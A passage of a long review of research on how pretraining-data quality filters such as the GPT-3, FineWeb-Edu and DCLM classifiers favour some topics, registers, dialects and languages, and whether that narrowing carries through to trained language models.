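|---|---|
| Entirely about Trump and the election, rather than food | +35 points |
| Entirely about sports, rather than food | +25 |
| Entirely about music, rather than food | +11 |
| Entirely about Christmas, dress and holidays, rather than food | −6 |
| Twice as long | +9 |
| Contains a first- or second-person pronoun, such as "I" or "you" | −5 |
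| Contains a third-person pronoun | no significant change |

The pronoun result is the best evidence here about register, since these pronouns are typical of conversation. The filter gave lower scores to articles that contained them, but the effect was small, and topic affected scores far more. By these estimates, an article with such a pronoun would make up the loss if it were about 50% longer. The measure is crude, since an article with a single "we" counts the same as one with many. The regression explains 34% of the variation in scores, so other differences in wording may matter too.

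To compare schools, the researchers averaged the scores for each newspaper and regressed the averages on facts about the school and its surroundings, using data from 968 schools. They also ran versions that added the school's racial makeup or the Republican share of the county's 2016 vote. In the table, "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Factor | Main model | With race | With vote share |
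|---|---|---|---|
| County all rural, rather than all urban | −6.9 points | −7.3 | −2.1 (n.s.) |
| All adults have a degree, rather than none | +5.9 | +4.9 | +6.7 |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 | +0.7 (n.s.) | +0.3 (n.s.) |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Public school, rather than private | +1.5 | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| Variation explained | 14.0% | 15.2% | 16.4% |

Each effect is small, but together they can produce a sizable gap. Suppose one school has 2,000 students and is in a fully urban county, where 65% of local adults have a degree and the median home costs $800,000. Another has 250 students and is in a fully rural county, where 15% of local adults have a degree and the median home costs $100,000. Under the main model, the first school's newspaper would score about 15 points higher on average.

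The study's best-known finding, that the filter favors wealthy areas, is also its least secure. Home values were significant only in the smallest of the three models. The rural effect also lost significance when vote share was included, probably because rural counties tend to vote Republican, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Education, school size and being a public school were significant in all three models, though the public school effect is hard to explain by privilege alone. The shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect.

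The school regressions also leave out topic and length. If students at large urban schools write longer articles and cover national politics more often, the filter could produce this pattern without responding to dialect or tone. Articles from small rural schools would still get lower scores, but a developer would need a different remedy.

Gururangan and colleagues name several other limits. Their schools all had internet access and had chosen the same template, so the sample probably omits both the poorest and the richest schools. Teachers may have shaped some articles. A ZIP code can contain very different schools, and the census figures come from a single point in time. The results may not apply to other kinds of writing, such as social media.

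### The filter against other judges of quality

A filter that scores text this way might still be selecting good writing. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by comparing its scores with three kinds of human judgment.

Scores did not differ significantly between 9,900 articles from news sources that fact-checkers rate highly for factual reliability and 7,700 from sources they rate poorly. One article that falsely claimed Germany was starving unvaccinated people to death read like news and got 93 points.

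To study writing ability, the researchers used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The examiners' grades correlated with the filter's scores at only 0.12, so they accounted for about 1% of the variation in those scores. The essay question had a much larger effect. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 74 points, while the other seven questions averaged between 4 and 22. The researchers suggest that one low-scoring question, about traveling with a tour guide, drew out personal experiences. That may partly explain the low scores, but the question with the lowest average was an abstract one about whether students should learn ideas or facts. Words about students and school also lowered the scores of the opinion pieces, so topic probably affected the filter's scores for these essays too.

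Books that had won a Pulitzer Prize were scored as examples of literary merit. The winning poetry and plays scored below the winning nonfiction and novels, and even below fan fiction.

The filter can still be useful for its original task of picking out text like the reference corpora from a junk-filled crawl. But among texts that are already competent, its score is a poor guide to quality because it responds mainly to topic and genre. The human judgments are not neutral either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that people trust news more readily if it matches their politics, and that about 84% of Pulitzer Prizes had gone to white authors by 2016.

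### Whose websites the filters keep

*AboutMe* covers a much wider group of writers. It used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to learn who ran each site, and used the filters to score one other page chosen at random from each. Software sorted the owners into 7.7 million organizations and 2.6 million individuals, picked out the roles that individuals claimed, such as "designer" or "mother", and assigned a country to 6.5 million sites.

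The ten filters were four classifiers with different reference corpora, a Wikipedia perplexity score, a set of hand-written rules and four language detectors. For most of the scoring models, the researchers asked whose pages would remain if a developer kept only the top 10% of scores, and whose would be removed if the developer dropped the bottom 10%. If a filter scored one role's pages no differently from the rest, that role's rate would be about 10% in both columns of this table.

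| Filter | Roles most often in the top 10% | Roles most often in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, GPT-3's mix of references | correspondent 38%, game developer 37% | home inspector 33%, realtor 24% |
| Classifier, pages linked from Reddit | game developer 43%, game designer 39% | home inspector 31%, residential specialist 27% |
| Classifier, pages cited by Wikipedia | correspondent 32%, mayor 30% | quilter 25%, home inspector 24% |
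| Classifier, Wikipedia | laureate 35%, soprano 33% | wedding planner 21%, home inspector 20% |
| Perplexity, Wikipedia | law clerk 30%, litigator 26% | jewelry designer 17%, lighting designer 16% |

The top-scoring roles closely reflect each classifier's reference corpus. Reddit users link to pages about games and software, and Wikipedia has many articles about musicians. The low-scoring roles vary less between classifiers. Home inspectors score poorly on all four, although nobody chose a reference corpus to exclude them.

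Suppose a developer applied all four classifiers and dropped any page that scored in the bottom 10% on any of them. If the same home inspectors failed every time, about 33% of home inspectors' pages would be removed. If the failures were independent, 72% would be removed, compared with 34% of pages in general. Nobody has measured where the actual share falls between 33% and 72%, but independence is unlikely because these classifiers share reference text.

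Some of the roles hint at register. The Wikipedia classifier put 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma" in its bottom tenth, and 18% or 19% for "mama", "mommy" and "mummy". People who choose those words over "mother" probably write casually elsewhere on the site, although many may also be writing about family life, which an encyclopedia rarely covers. fastText's English detector placed 29% of the "mummy" pages in its top tenth. But a high English score would not stop a Wikipedia classifier from removing them, because developers normally use the detector only to remove low-scoring pages.

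Specialist vocabulary tended to strengthen these preferences. A filter that already favored a role gave even higher scores to pages with many words specific to that role. For the lowest-scoring roles, such words had no effect or lowered scores further. A page full of home inspection terms may show expertise, but the terms don't raise its score if the reference corpus contains little about home inspection.

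The researchers also compared scores with survey ratings of occupational prestige. More prestigious occupations tended to score higher on all five model-based quality filters, but the correlations were only 0.17 to 0.23, so prestige accounts for about 3% to 5% of the differences in score among occupations. Salary was significantly related to the perplexity score and the hand-written rules, but not to any of the four classifiers. The prestige and salary figures are American, although the websites come from many countries.

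Individuals generally scored higher than organizations, although the researchers had expected the reverse because organizations can afford editors. The classifier that used GPT-3's references put 15% of individuals' pages in its top tenth, compared with 8% of organizations' pages, and individuals scored higher within 92% of topics. The one exception was the classifier based on pages that Wikipedia cites, which favored individuals within only 32% of topics.

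Organizations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive, and many are product lists. The finding is evidence against the idea that filters simply reward institutions. It is weaker evidence about informal writing, because an individual's website might contain either a composer's polished biography or a chatty diary.

### Three meanings of Anglophone bias

"Anglophone bias" can mean favoring English over other languages, the main English-speaking countries over other places where people write in English, or standard English over other varieties.

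#### English over other languages

In an English corpus, the preference for English is open and deliberate. The harder cases are pages that are only partly in English, or whose English a detector fails to recognize. *AboutMe* examined paragraphs that detectors had labeled as not English. Some were in English but contained names of products, people or places outside the English-speaking world. Others were in Chinese, Spanish or Polish, often because the page repeated its content in several languages. Most pipelines accept or reject whole pages, so they can discard English text because of a neighboring paragraph.

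#### The main English-speaking countries over others

CLD2, one of the English detectors, was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Topic is part of the reason, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a low-scoring group about industrial equipment and production. But when the researchers controlled for topic, length and whether the owner was an individual, Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent on all four detectors.

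The same regressions estimate the effect of coming from a "core Anglophone" country (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia or New Zealand) separately from the effect of the continent, so a fair comparison between places has to add the two. The last column below does this for an American page and an Asian page that match on the other factors. Effects are in standard deviations of the filter's scores.

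| Filter | Effect of a core Anglophone country | American page minus Asian page |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, GPT-3's mix of references | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| Classifier, pages linked from Reddit | −0.07 | +0.04 |
| Classifier, pages cited by Wikipedia | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Classifier, Wikipedia | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| Perplexity, Wikipedia | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| fastText English detector | +0.11 | +0.19 |

The fastText detector and the other three detectors favored the core English-speaking countries, while the four quality classifiers favored the other countries, possibly because people there often write in English for outsiders, such as on travel sites, and may write more formally for them. The classifiers' results don't support the claim that resemblance to Wikipedia or news favors writers from the core countries.

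These differences are all small compared with those between topics. The classifier with GPT-3's references scored a page about news almost one standard deviation higher than a comparable page about cleaning and repairs.

National wealth had no clear effect either. A country's gross domestic product was weakly related to its scores on three of the filters, but no relationship was significant without China, which has a very large economy and often the lowest scores. This does not contradict the student newspaper study, which compared school neighborhoods within the United States rather than whole countries, but it means that the study's findings about wealth cannot be extended to the rest of the world.

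#### Standard English over other varieties

The best evidence concerns African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans use. "He be driving", for example, means that he habitually drives. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used software to look for it in 12 open pretraining corpora. The software identified it in about 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb but in only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, so it was about 30 times rarer after the educational-value filter.

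They also ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on a set of web documents, half of which their software had labeled as African American Language and half as the mainstream English of white Americans. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American Language documents lower scores on average.

The labels are a serious weakness of the filter experiment. The labeling software was trained on Twitter data. When three native speakers checked a sample from another web corpus, they found features of African American Language in only 45% of the texts that the software rated 50% to 60% likely to contain it. Among texts rated above 90%, only 23% had such features, and many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The filter experiment used documents rated at least 80% likely, so it may partly have measured how filters treat such lists. The documents labeled African American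 were also about a third shorter on average, and shorter text tends to score lower on several filters. The result is consistent with a preference for standard English, but the lists and the difference in length could also have contributed to it.

Two of the three exceptions were filters with Wikipedia among their references. The musicians' names may have raised these filters' scores more than the dialect lowered them, since *AboutMe* found that a Wikipedia classifier put music pages in its top tenth twice as often as average.

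Deas and colleagues also compared interview-style dialogue, song lyrics and tweets, all in African American Language. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the dialogue transcripts highest, so speech does not always rank last. However, the team had joined consecutive turns by the same speaker, which makes a transcript look more like continuous prose. A raw voice message without punctuation could score much lower.

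This is the closest recent work to the two older studies. A brief search for 2025 and 2026 papers found none that reran the student newspaper comparison or the *AboutMe* design on the DCLM or FineWeb-Edu classifier. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a broad review, still relies on those two studies to describe whose writing is excluded by quality filters. Most of the evidence on how current classifiers treat different writers is therefore indirect, and there is none on how combinations of these classifiers treat them.

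### Borrowed standards in other languages

Outside English, developers often rely on Wikipedia as the reference corpus, but its language editions differ greatly. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, applied basic web-cleaning steps to every edition except the English one. Removing wrong-script characters, exact copies and near-copies eliminated 29% of all articles.

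Near-copies were the main problem, because automated programs had produced huge numbers of articles by filling in templates. Removing near-copies eliminated 80% of the 6.1 million articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. The large Swedish and Dutch editions lost 47% and 35%. Removing exact copies alone eliminated almost 60% of the articles in the Yorùbá edition, and many of those contained only the Yorùbá word for "reference".

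A perplexity model trained on such an edition without cleaning would learn the templates and give good scores to pages that repeat stock phrases about towns and populations, and poor scores to ordinary prose by native speakers. Human-written articles can also be poor references. According to earlier work cited by Tatariya and colleagues, the Yorùbá and Twi editions appear to be largely the work of non-native writers and lack the accent marks that speakers need. A filter trained on those editions could therefore give poor scores to correctly written Yorùbá and Twi.

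Some small languages are exceptions. The researchers sorted the editions into four quality groups, and 113 editions in languages with very few digital resources were in the best group, perhaps because they have dedicated moderators. A developer therefore has to check each edition rather than judge it by its size.

The alternative is to borrow the criteria from English. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, did this for 100 languages in three steps:

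1. They took a random 0.1% of the web text in each language, about 5 million documents in all, and had a language model translate it into English.
2. They scored the translations with the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers.
3. They trained a small network to predict those scores from the original, untranslated text.

The network can then score new pages without translating them. The researchers translated foreign pages into English, rather than English pages into other languages, so that the training examples would reflect what people write in each language. They also told the translation model to preserve style and even mistakes. But each score is based on the English version, so if the translator turns a local dialect into ordinary English, or makes a natural sentence sound awkward, the network learns to associate the original with the wrong score.

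Sabolčec and colleagues report that their method does no harm on benchmarks of regional and cultural knowledge. This is a useful check on whether local facts survive, but a model could answer questions about Nigerian history correctly even if the filter had removed most Nigerian forum posts. For some less common languages, the researchers tested the classifier by checking whether it scored machine-written, encyclopedia-like text above ordinary web pages. The test shows that the English preference transferred, but not that it suits the language, because the test already counts encyclopedic writing as better.

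The agreement described earlier between classifiers trained on Nordic and French text raises the same difficulty. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* treats such agreement as evidence that languages share features of quality. But the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the classifier responds to meaning or to formatting that recurs in the reference data, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles and question-and-answer text. If the classifier responds to formatting, it could spread a single standard of presentation to a hundred languages while appearing to be a universal measure of quality.

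### The argument from language ideology

The claim by Gururangan and colleagues that nobody can assemble a corpus without adopting a language ideology has roughly four premises:

1. Nobody can collect all writing, or a uniform random sample of it, so anyone who builds a corpus has to select.
2. To select by quality is to treat some uses of language as more valuable than others.
3. No single standard of good writing fits every purpose. The GPT-3 filter disagrees with fact-checkers, examiners and prize juries, all of whom have assumptions of their own.
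4. The way people write varies with where they live, their education and their social group, so a choice among texts is partly a choice among people.

From these premises they also conclude that there is no truly general-purpose corpus.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The student newspaper results and a century of work on dialects support the fourth, though the newspaper results also suggest that the link between who wrote a text and how it scores can be weak. Most of the disagreement is about the second and third premises.

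An obvious objection to the second argument is that it would count against any filter. Removing spam or pages of cookie notices also requires a standard, and hardly anyone would call that an injustice to a group of speakers. If every possible filter embodies an ideology, pointing this out gives a developer no reason to prefer one filter to another. Gururangan and colleagues accept much of this. They say that some selection is inevitable, and ask developers to document and justify their criteria rather than stop filtering.

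The reply works against anyone who uses "ideology" as an accusation, but some standards are still easier to defend than others. People who disagree about grammar, politics and taste can still agree that a cookie notice teaches a model very little. They have no such agreement about the forum post on the footbridge, which contains the same facts as the encyclopedia sentence, so a developer who drops both the notice and the post needs a separate reason for dropping the post.

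A different objection to the third premise is that fact-checkers and poetry juries measure different things, so their disagreement does not show that quality is merely a matter of opinion. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* hypothesizes that quality is "a measurable density of information and logical coherence". That standard is reasonable, and the forum post would do well on it. But the paper's classifier used random web pages as negative examples, on the assumption that these are mostly boilerplate, informal prose or noise. This grouped informal prose with the negative examples from the start, whether or not it was dense and coherent. It is a clear case of what linguists call a language ideology, because a belief about style entered the filter without an argument for it.

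A developer can avoid the dispute over what good writing is by claiming only that the selected text trains a better model. Gururangan and colleagues allow that defense, because they hold that the right standard depends on the purpose. A filter that favors expository prose may suit a model that answers exam questions. But a chatbot for the general public also has to understand people who write as they talk, so its developer has to show that the model still understands them.

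Being left out of training data doesn't always harm the writer. *AboutMe* notes that some people would rather keep their work out, for reasons of copyright or consent. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more African American Language without involving its speakers could threaten their privacy or spread caricatures of how they talk. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English, so a model may need to understand a variety of language that its users don't want it to imitate.

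## Whether the narrowing reaches the trained model

Removing forum posts from a corpus matters to a model's users only if the model turns out differently as a result. Three links have to hold for that to happen, and researchers have measured some of them but only assume others:

| Link | One filter | Several filters combined |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering changes the mix of registers | Measured | Assumed |
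| The mix changes what a model learns in pretraining | Partly measured | Assumed |
| The change survives later training and affects how the model handles informal text or dialect | Assumed | Assumed |

### The mix before and after filtering

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) has the best figures for the first link. They cleaned and deduplicated a web crawl, which left 200 billion tokens, and trained a small classifier to sort the pages into 24 formats. A format covers a page's style, purpose and venue, so it is close to a register but not identical. A "knowledge article", for example, must have a neutral style and come from a reputable source or a moderated site such as Wikipedia.

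They then selected the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens twice, once with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and once with the DCLM classifier. Both selections contain about 15% of the corpus, so strictness cannot explain the differences between them.

| Format | Share of corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| News article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
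| Comment section or forum | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Transcript of speech | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The FineWeb-Edu filter passes roughly 63% of knowledge articles and 8% of comment sections, a ratio of 8:1, which is much as critics of encyclopedic filtering would expect. The DCLM filter passes roughly 29% of knowledge articles and 22% of comment sections, a ratio of only 1.3:1, and its selection contains a larger share of comments, transcripts and fiction than the corpus it was drawn from. The Reddit answers among its reference texts probably account for some of this.

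Both filters also reduce the share of news, which is edited and fairly formal, so neither is simply a formality detector.

Some developers apply both filters. *IMU-1* (2026), the report on a small language model, describes training on DCLM-edu, a version of the DCLM corpus that keeps only pages scoring above a cutoff on the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The developers raised that cutoff from 2.75 to 3.2 for the second stage of training.

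Wettig and colleagues did not report the mix after both filters, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If the filters' results were independent within each format, 18% of knowledge articles and 1.8% of comment sections would pass both, a gap of 10:1. If the results overlapped as much as the pass rates allow, the gap would be under 4:1. Adding the DCLM filter to FineWeb-Edu's could therefore widen the original 8:1 gap a little or shrink it a lot.

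### What a filtered model predicts badly

Wettig and colleagues also trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens from each filter's selection. They measured the models' perplexity on held-out pages from the corpus before quality filtering. They trained further models on pages drawn at random, but with the same proportions of topics and formats as each selection.

| Training text | Perplexity on held-out web pages |
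|---|---|
| Random sample of the corpus | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu selection | 14.7 |
| Random pages in FineWeb-Edu's proportions | 12.9 |
| DCLM selection | 14.0 |
| Random pages in DCLM's proportions | 12.5 |

Each filter made the resulting model worse at predicting ordinary web text. These are base models, trained only on next-word prediction, so later tuning cannot be the cause. This is the most direct evidence that a quality filter narrows the model as well as the corpus.

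The proportions of topics and formats explain only about a third of the increase for FineWeb-Edu and a fifth for DCLM. Most of it comes from which pages the filters choose within each topic and format. The table of formats can therefore make a filtered corpus look more varied than it is. For example, DCLM's selection includes many comment sections, but most of these may read like explanations.

The held-out pages also include advertisements, product lists and some spam, and few people would mind a model predicting those badly. The study gives one perplexity figure for all the pages, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from reviews, blogs and conversation. Measuring perplexity separately for each format would show this without new training.

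### Training on one register at a time

A more drastic way to test the second link is to train a model on a single register. Myntti and colleagues did this with models of 1.71 billion parameters, each trained on about 100 billion tokens from their register-labeled crawl. They averaged the models' accuracy over nine multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

| Training text | Average accuracy |
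|---|---|
| Pages that are both instructions and informational description | 46.5% |
| All registers, in their natural proportions | 45.7% |
| Opinion, including reviews and sermons | 44.7% |
| How-to instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative, including news and blogs | 44.1% |
| Informational description | 43.7% |
| Forum discussion | 43.1% |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2% |
| News only | 41.8% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

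Formality does not predict this ranking well. News ranked below forum discussion and transcribed speech. Opinion, which many quality filters would not seek out, ranked above informational description as a whole.

The models also had different strengths. The one trained on instructions was among the best at physical reasoning and at choosing a sensible end to a passage, but among the worst on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The narrative model did well on questions about social situations but barely beat guessing on the harder of two science tests. Some of these differences must be due to topic, since instructions often describe physical tasks and stories usually involve people.

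In a second experiment, the researchers mixed registers in equal parts. A mix of instructions, descriptions and pages combining the two scored 46.6%, and adding opinion raised this to 47.5%, the best result in the study. Adding narrative gave 47.2%. Adding forum discussion lowered the score to 46.4%, and adding speech left it almost unchanged at 46.5%.

Every model in this experiment had the same budget, so each new register left less room for the others. The researchers acknowledge that the forum posts may have done no harm themselves and merely displaced more useful text. The researchers also trained only one model on each mixture, so a difference of a few tenths of a point could be chance.

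None of the nine benchmarks tests whether a model understands a forum thread or a transcribed voice message, so the model trained on forums may have been the best at reading forums without its scores showing it. Myntti and colleagues note a similar gap for lyrics, since no benchmark in the set measures poetic ability.

### Choosing text for variety

If narrow text limits what a model learns, deliberately varied text might help it. In *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model*, Estève, Servan and colleagues (2026) tested this on French. They used a 200-million-parameter version of ModernBERT, a type of model that analyzes text instead of writing it.

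The researchers started every training set with the same 105 million words, drawn at random from French Wikipedia and the OPUS text collection. To build a diverse set, a program then searched the remaining sentences for ones that would increase the entropy of the vocabulary, which is higher when a text uses many different words and uses them more evenly. From each batch of such sentences, it added the one that raised entropy most. The researchers compared every diverse set with a random set of about the same size, and used the same amount of computation to train a model on each.

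The diverse and random models performed about equally well when the whole model was trained further on each task. When the model was frozen and only a small output layer was trained on top of it, diversity clearly helped on two of the six tasks. One of these was a test of language understanding with 152 labels, where the model trained on 150 million words of diverse text scored 61.5 and its random counterpart scored 51.9. The advantage had disappeared at about 400 million words.

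The experiment concerns variety of words, not of registers, and results from a small French model that labels text may not apply to a large model that writes it. But it shows that differences due to pretraining text can be clear in a frozen model and disappear after further training, and the same could happen with a chatbot.

### Rewriting as a second route

A developer can also narrow the registers in a corpus by keeping a page and having a language model rewrite it in another style. *Nemotron-CC* describes using a model with 12 billion parameters to rewrite text in the style of Wikipedia. The developers produced 336 billion tokens of Wikipedia-style prose from 403 billion tokens of low-rated text. They produced another 373 billion tokens of it from 451 billion tokens of high-rated text, along with summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers.

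They had noticed that low-rated pages contained more noise and errors, and wanted to remove these without losing the useful information. The process had four steps:

1. Software split each page into segments of complete lines, short enough for the segment and the instructions to fit within 512 tokens.
2. The language model rewrote each segment.
3. Software removed stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:" and discarded results shorter than 50 tokens.
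4. It joined the segments from each page back together.

A good rewrite of the forum post about the Mill Lane footbridge would look much like the encyclopedia version, with the date, the cracks and the eight months of repairs intact. A model trained on it could learn the same facts about the bridge. But the rewrite would contain no example of people writing "heads up" to warn their neighbors, of "shut" used to mean "closed", or of an accurate post without capital letters. Rewriting the post loses only its register, while a filter that drops the post loses the facts as well.

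The separation is not perfect, because the encyclopedia version leaves out "you'll need another way round", which is advice as well as style. Short texts could also disappear. The encyclopedia sentence has 28 words, so if the post were a page of its own, its rewrite would probably fall below the 50-token minimum.

Two of the three classifiers in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's rewriting experiment were built by Nvidia for this corpus. The mean scores from these two classifiers rose from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59, larger increases than with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. If a developer filtered the corpus again after rewriting, the new style would therefore improve a page's chances of being kept. In a separate test of FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the average score rose in all 26 subject areas.

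The *Nemotron-CC* developers trained four models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each to measure the effect on models. Rewriting the low-rated pages raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 52.5 to 54.0. The largest gain was on a test of commonsense questions, from 36.9 to 41.6. The MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1, which the developers thought might be because the rewriting had introduced false information.

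The other two models trained on a blend with more high-rated text. One trained on the high-rated pages eight times and scored 55.8. The other trained on them four times, with synthetic text replacing the other four repetitions, and scored 56.7. Because the synthetic text mixed several types, this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of Wikipedia style in particular.

Even for low-rated pages, it is unclear whether the new register helped. The rewriting removed errors and repetition as well as changing the style, and no model was trained on pages that had been cleaned up but kept their original style. If such a model did as well as one trained on the Wikipedia-style version, developers could get the benefit of rewriting without making everything sound like an encyclopedia.

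The developers say that they did not check how faithful the rewrites were and that the risk of losing diversity needs more work. The published corpus contains both the original low-rated pages and the rewrites, so how much informal writing a model is trained on depends on which parts its developer uses.

### What later training can hide

Few people use a base model directly. Developers usually train it further on sample requests and answers (instruction tuning), then reward it for responses that people or other models prefer (preference training). Both stages affect how a chatbot writes, and both can favor tidy standard English.

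This makes it hard to trace a chatbot's behavior back to its pretraining corpus. If a chatbot treats the African American Language sentence "He be driving" as a mistake for "He is driving", the base model may have seen too few examples to learn the difference, or it may have learned the difference and then been tuned on examples in which the helpful answer was to correct the grammar. Tuning could also fill a gap left by pretraining, as it seems to have done for the French models.

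Understanding and writing need separate tests, because a model that always replies in formal prose may still understand informal questions well. Comparing chatbots from different companies would not isolate the effect of the filters, because their corpora, sizes and tuning also differ.

A limited search of papers from 2025 onward found no study that isolates the effect of pretraining filters on how a tuned model handles dialect, second-language English or informal text. Deas and colleagues did closely related work, but they scored texts with filters and did not train models on the results.

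The effect may also be limited, because a small share of a huge corpus can still be a lot of text. If comment sections make up 4.4% of FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens, as they did in the selection by Wettig and colleagues, that is about 57 billion tokens. *Nemotron-CC* estimates that only 0.2 trillion of FineWeb-Edu's tokens are left after near-copies are removed, and the same share of those would be roughly 9 billion. That may be enough to learn how people write in comment sections. The argument is weaker for African American Language, which was far rarer than comment sections in FineWeb-Edu to begin with.

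### The experiment that would separate the causes

The missing experiment would train identical models on corpora selected with one, two and three reference-similarity filters, and test them before and after the same tuning. *Gaperon* may have the closest published design. It compares four models with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 50 billion tokens from a different corpus: an unfiltered English corpus, two selections made with the project's own classifier, and FineWeb-Edu. These corpora differ in the filter used and its strictness, but none was built to test a combination of filters.

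A suitable set of filters would be a Wikipedia perplexity score, a copy of the GPT-3 classifier and the DCLM classifier. Using them singly, in pairs and all together gives seven filtered corpora, and a random sample for comparison makes eight. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes pretraining as "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text, so a model trained on the random sample should be good enough for a useful comparison.

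Every filtered corpus should contain the same number of tokens and the same share of the original pool, so that all are filtered equally strictly. For example, to keep 15% of the pages using three filters that can each reject a page, a developer would have to set each filter to pass about 53% if their decisions were independent, and a smaller share if they tended to agree.

A ninth corpus could help identify the cause. It would use all three filters but apply them separately within each register, so that the registers kept their original proportions. Wettig and colleagues used a similar method to combine their filters with chosen mixtures of topics and formats. If a model trained on this corpus didn't show the three-filter model's deficit, the mix of registers would be responsible. If the deficit remained, the cause would more likely be the choice of pages within each register.

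All the models would then take three kinds of test:

- *Prediction.* Researchers would measure perplexity on clean held-out text from each register, so that spam and menus could not affect the result.
- *Understanding.* The models would answer the same questions in standard English, as forum posts, as transcribed speech, in second-language English and in several dialects, with speakers of each variety writing or checking the questions. The important figure is how far accuracy falls from the standard version.
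- *Writing.* The models would continue informal conversations, and speakers would judge whether the replies fit or drift into formal prose.

After these tests, every model would receive the same instruction tuning and preference training and take the tests again. The pattern of results would help separate the explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The deficit in informal text grows from one filter to three, before and after tuning | Stacking narrows the model, and tuning does not repair it |
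| It grows before tuning but disappears afterward | Stacking narrows the base model, and tuning repairs it |
| It is the same for one, two and three filters, but absent for the random sample | Filtering matters, but stacking adds nothing at equal strictness |
| It appears only after tuning, equally in all the models | Tuning is the cause |

A university group could afford a small version. Wettig and colleagues report that one of their training runs took 183 hours on an Nvidia H100 data-center processor. At that rate, training three models on each of the nine corpora would take about 4,900 hours, plus time for tuning and testing. A null result at that size would not rule out an effect in larger models, and an effect found at that size might shrink in models trained on hundreds of times more text. Repeating the two most different conditions at a larger size would be a sensible next step.

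## What benchmark gains do and do not justify

Developers usually compare filters by training models on the filtered text and testing them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Filtering for resemblance works well by that standard, and anyone who worries about register bias has to account for the results. But few of the usual benchmarks contain anything like a forum post or a voice message, a gap already noted for the models trained on one register at a time.

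### The gains

*Nemotron-CC* has the most useful comparison of the large filtered datasets. It compares models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. The web dataset under test supplied 73% of those tokens, and a fixed mix of code, books, papers and other sources supplied the rest.

| Web text | Average of ten benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 53.2 | 42.9 |
| DCLM | 57.0 | 53.4 |
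| Nemotron-CC, whole dataset | 57.8 | 53.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 60.1 | 59.0 |

The high-quality part includes machine-written questions and answers, so filtering alone did not produce its score. The table also has no row for unfiltered text, but another pair of models provides a partial comparison. One model trained on web pages that included the low-rated ones and scored 48.2 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The other trained on the high-rated pages eight times, with less of everything else, and scored 53.4. Guessing would score 25, so a gain of 5.2 points is substantial for changing only the choice of web pages.

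Combining filters also did well on benchmarks. *Nemotron-CC* combines three classifiers and gives each page the highest of its three scores. This ensemble rated 25% of the text high, while single classifiers rated between 8% and 14% high. Models trained on text selected by a single classifier averaged between 58.0 and 59.0 on nine benchmarks, and the model trained on text selected by the ensemble averaged 59.4. The ensemble therefore supplied roughly two to three times as much text with no loss in average score, which matters to a developer who would otherwise have to repeat pages during training.

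The ensemble's small lead in average score is less secure because it depends on one test. On Social IQA, a three-choice test about social situations, the model trained on data selected by the DCLM classifier scored 33.9, barely better than guessing, while the ensemble's model scored 45.7. But the model trained on the published DCLM dataset scored 45.6 on the same test, so the low score may be a fluke. Without Social IQA, the DCLM classifier's model averages 61.5 and the ensemble's averages 61.1.

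The ensemble works like a union rule, so its success provides little evidence about vetoes. *Nemotron-CC* also reports some evidence on vetoes. When the developers applied hand-written rules and a perplexity filter based on Wikipedia and books to all web pages, the model scored 54.1 on MMLU. When they exempted the pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly, it scored 57.5, and the average of the other tests hardly changed (60.9 before, 60.6 after). Letting the older filters overrule the classifier seems to have reduced the model's knowledge somewhat, though the experiment cannot separate the effect of the perplexity filter from that of the rules.

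### Better scores, worse prediction of the reference text

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on filtered text often doesn't make it better at predicting the filter's reference corpus, though it should if the filter helps by finding text like that corpus. Their paper, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is a later version of their analysis of quality classifiers. They trained models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions of a web crawl, and repeated this with five reference sets, including chatbot instructions, scientific text and mathematical web pages.

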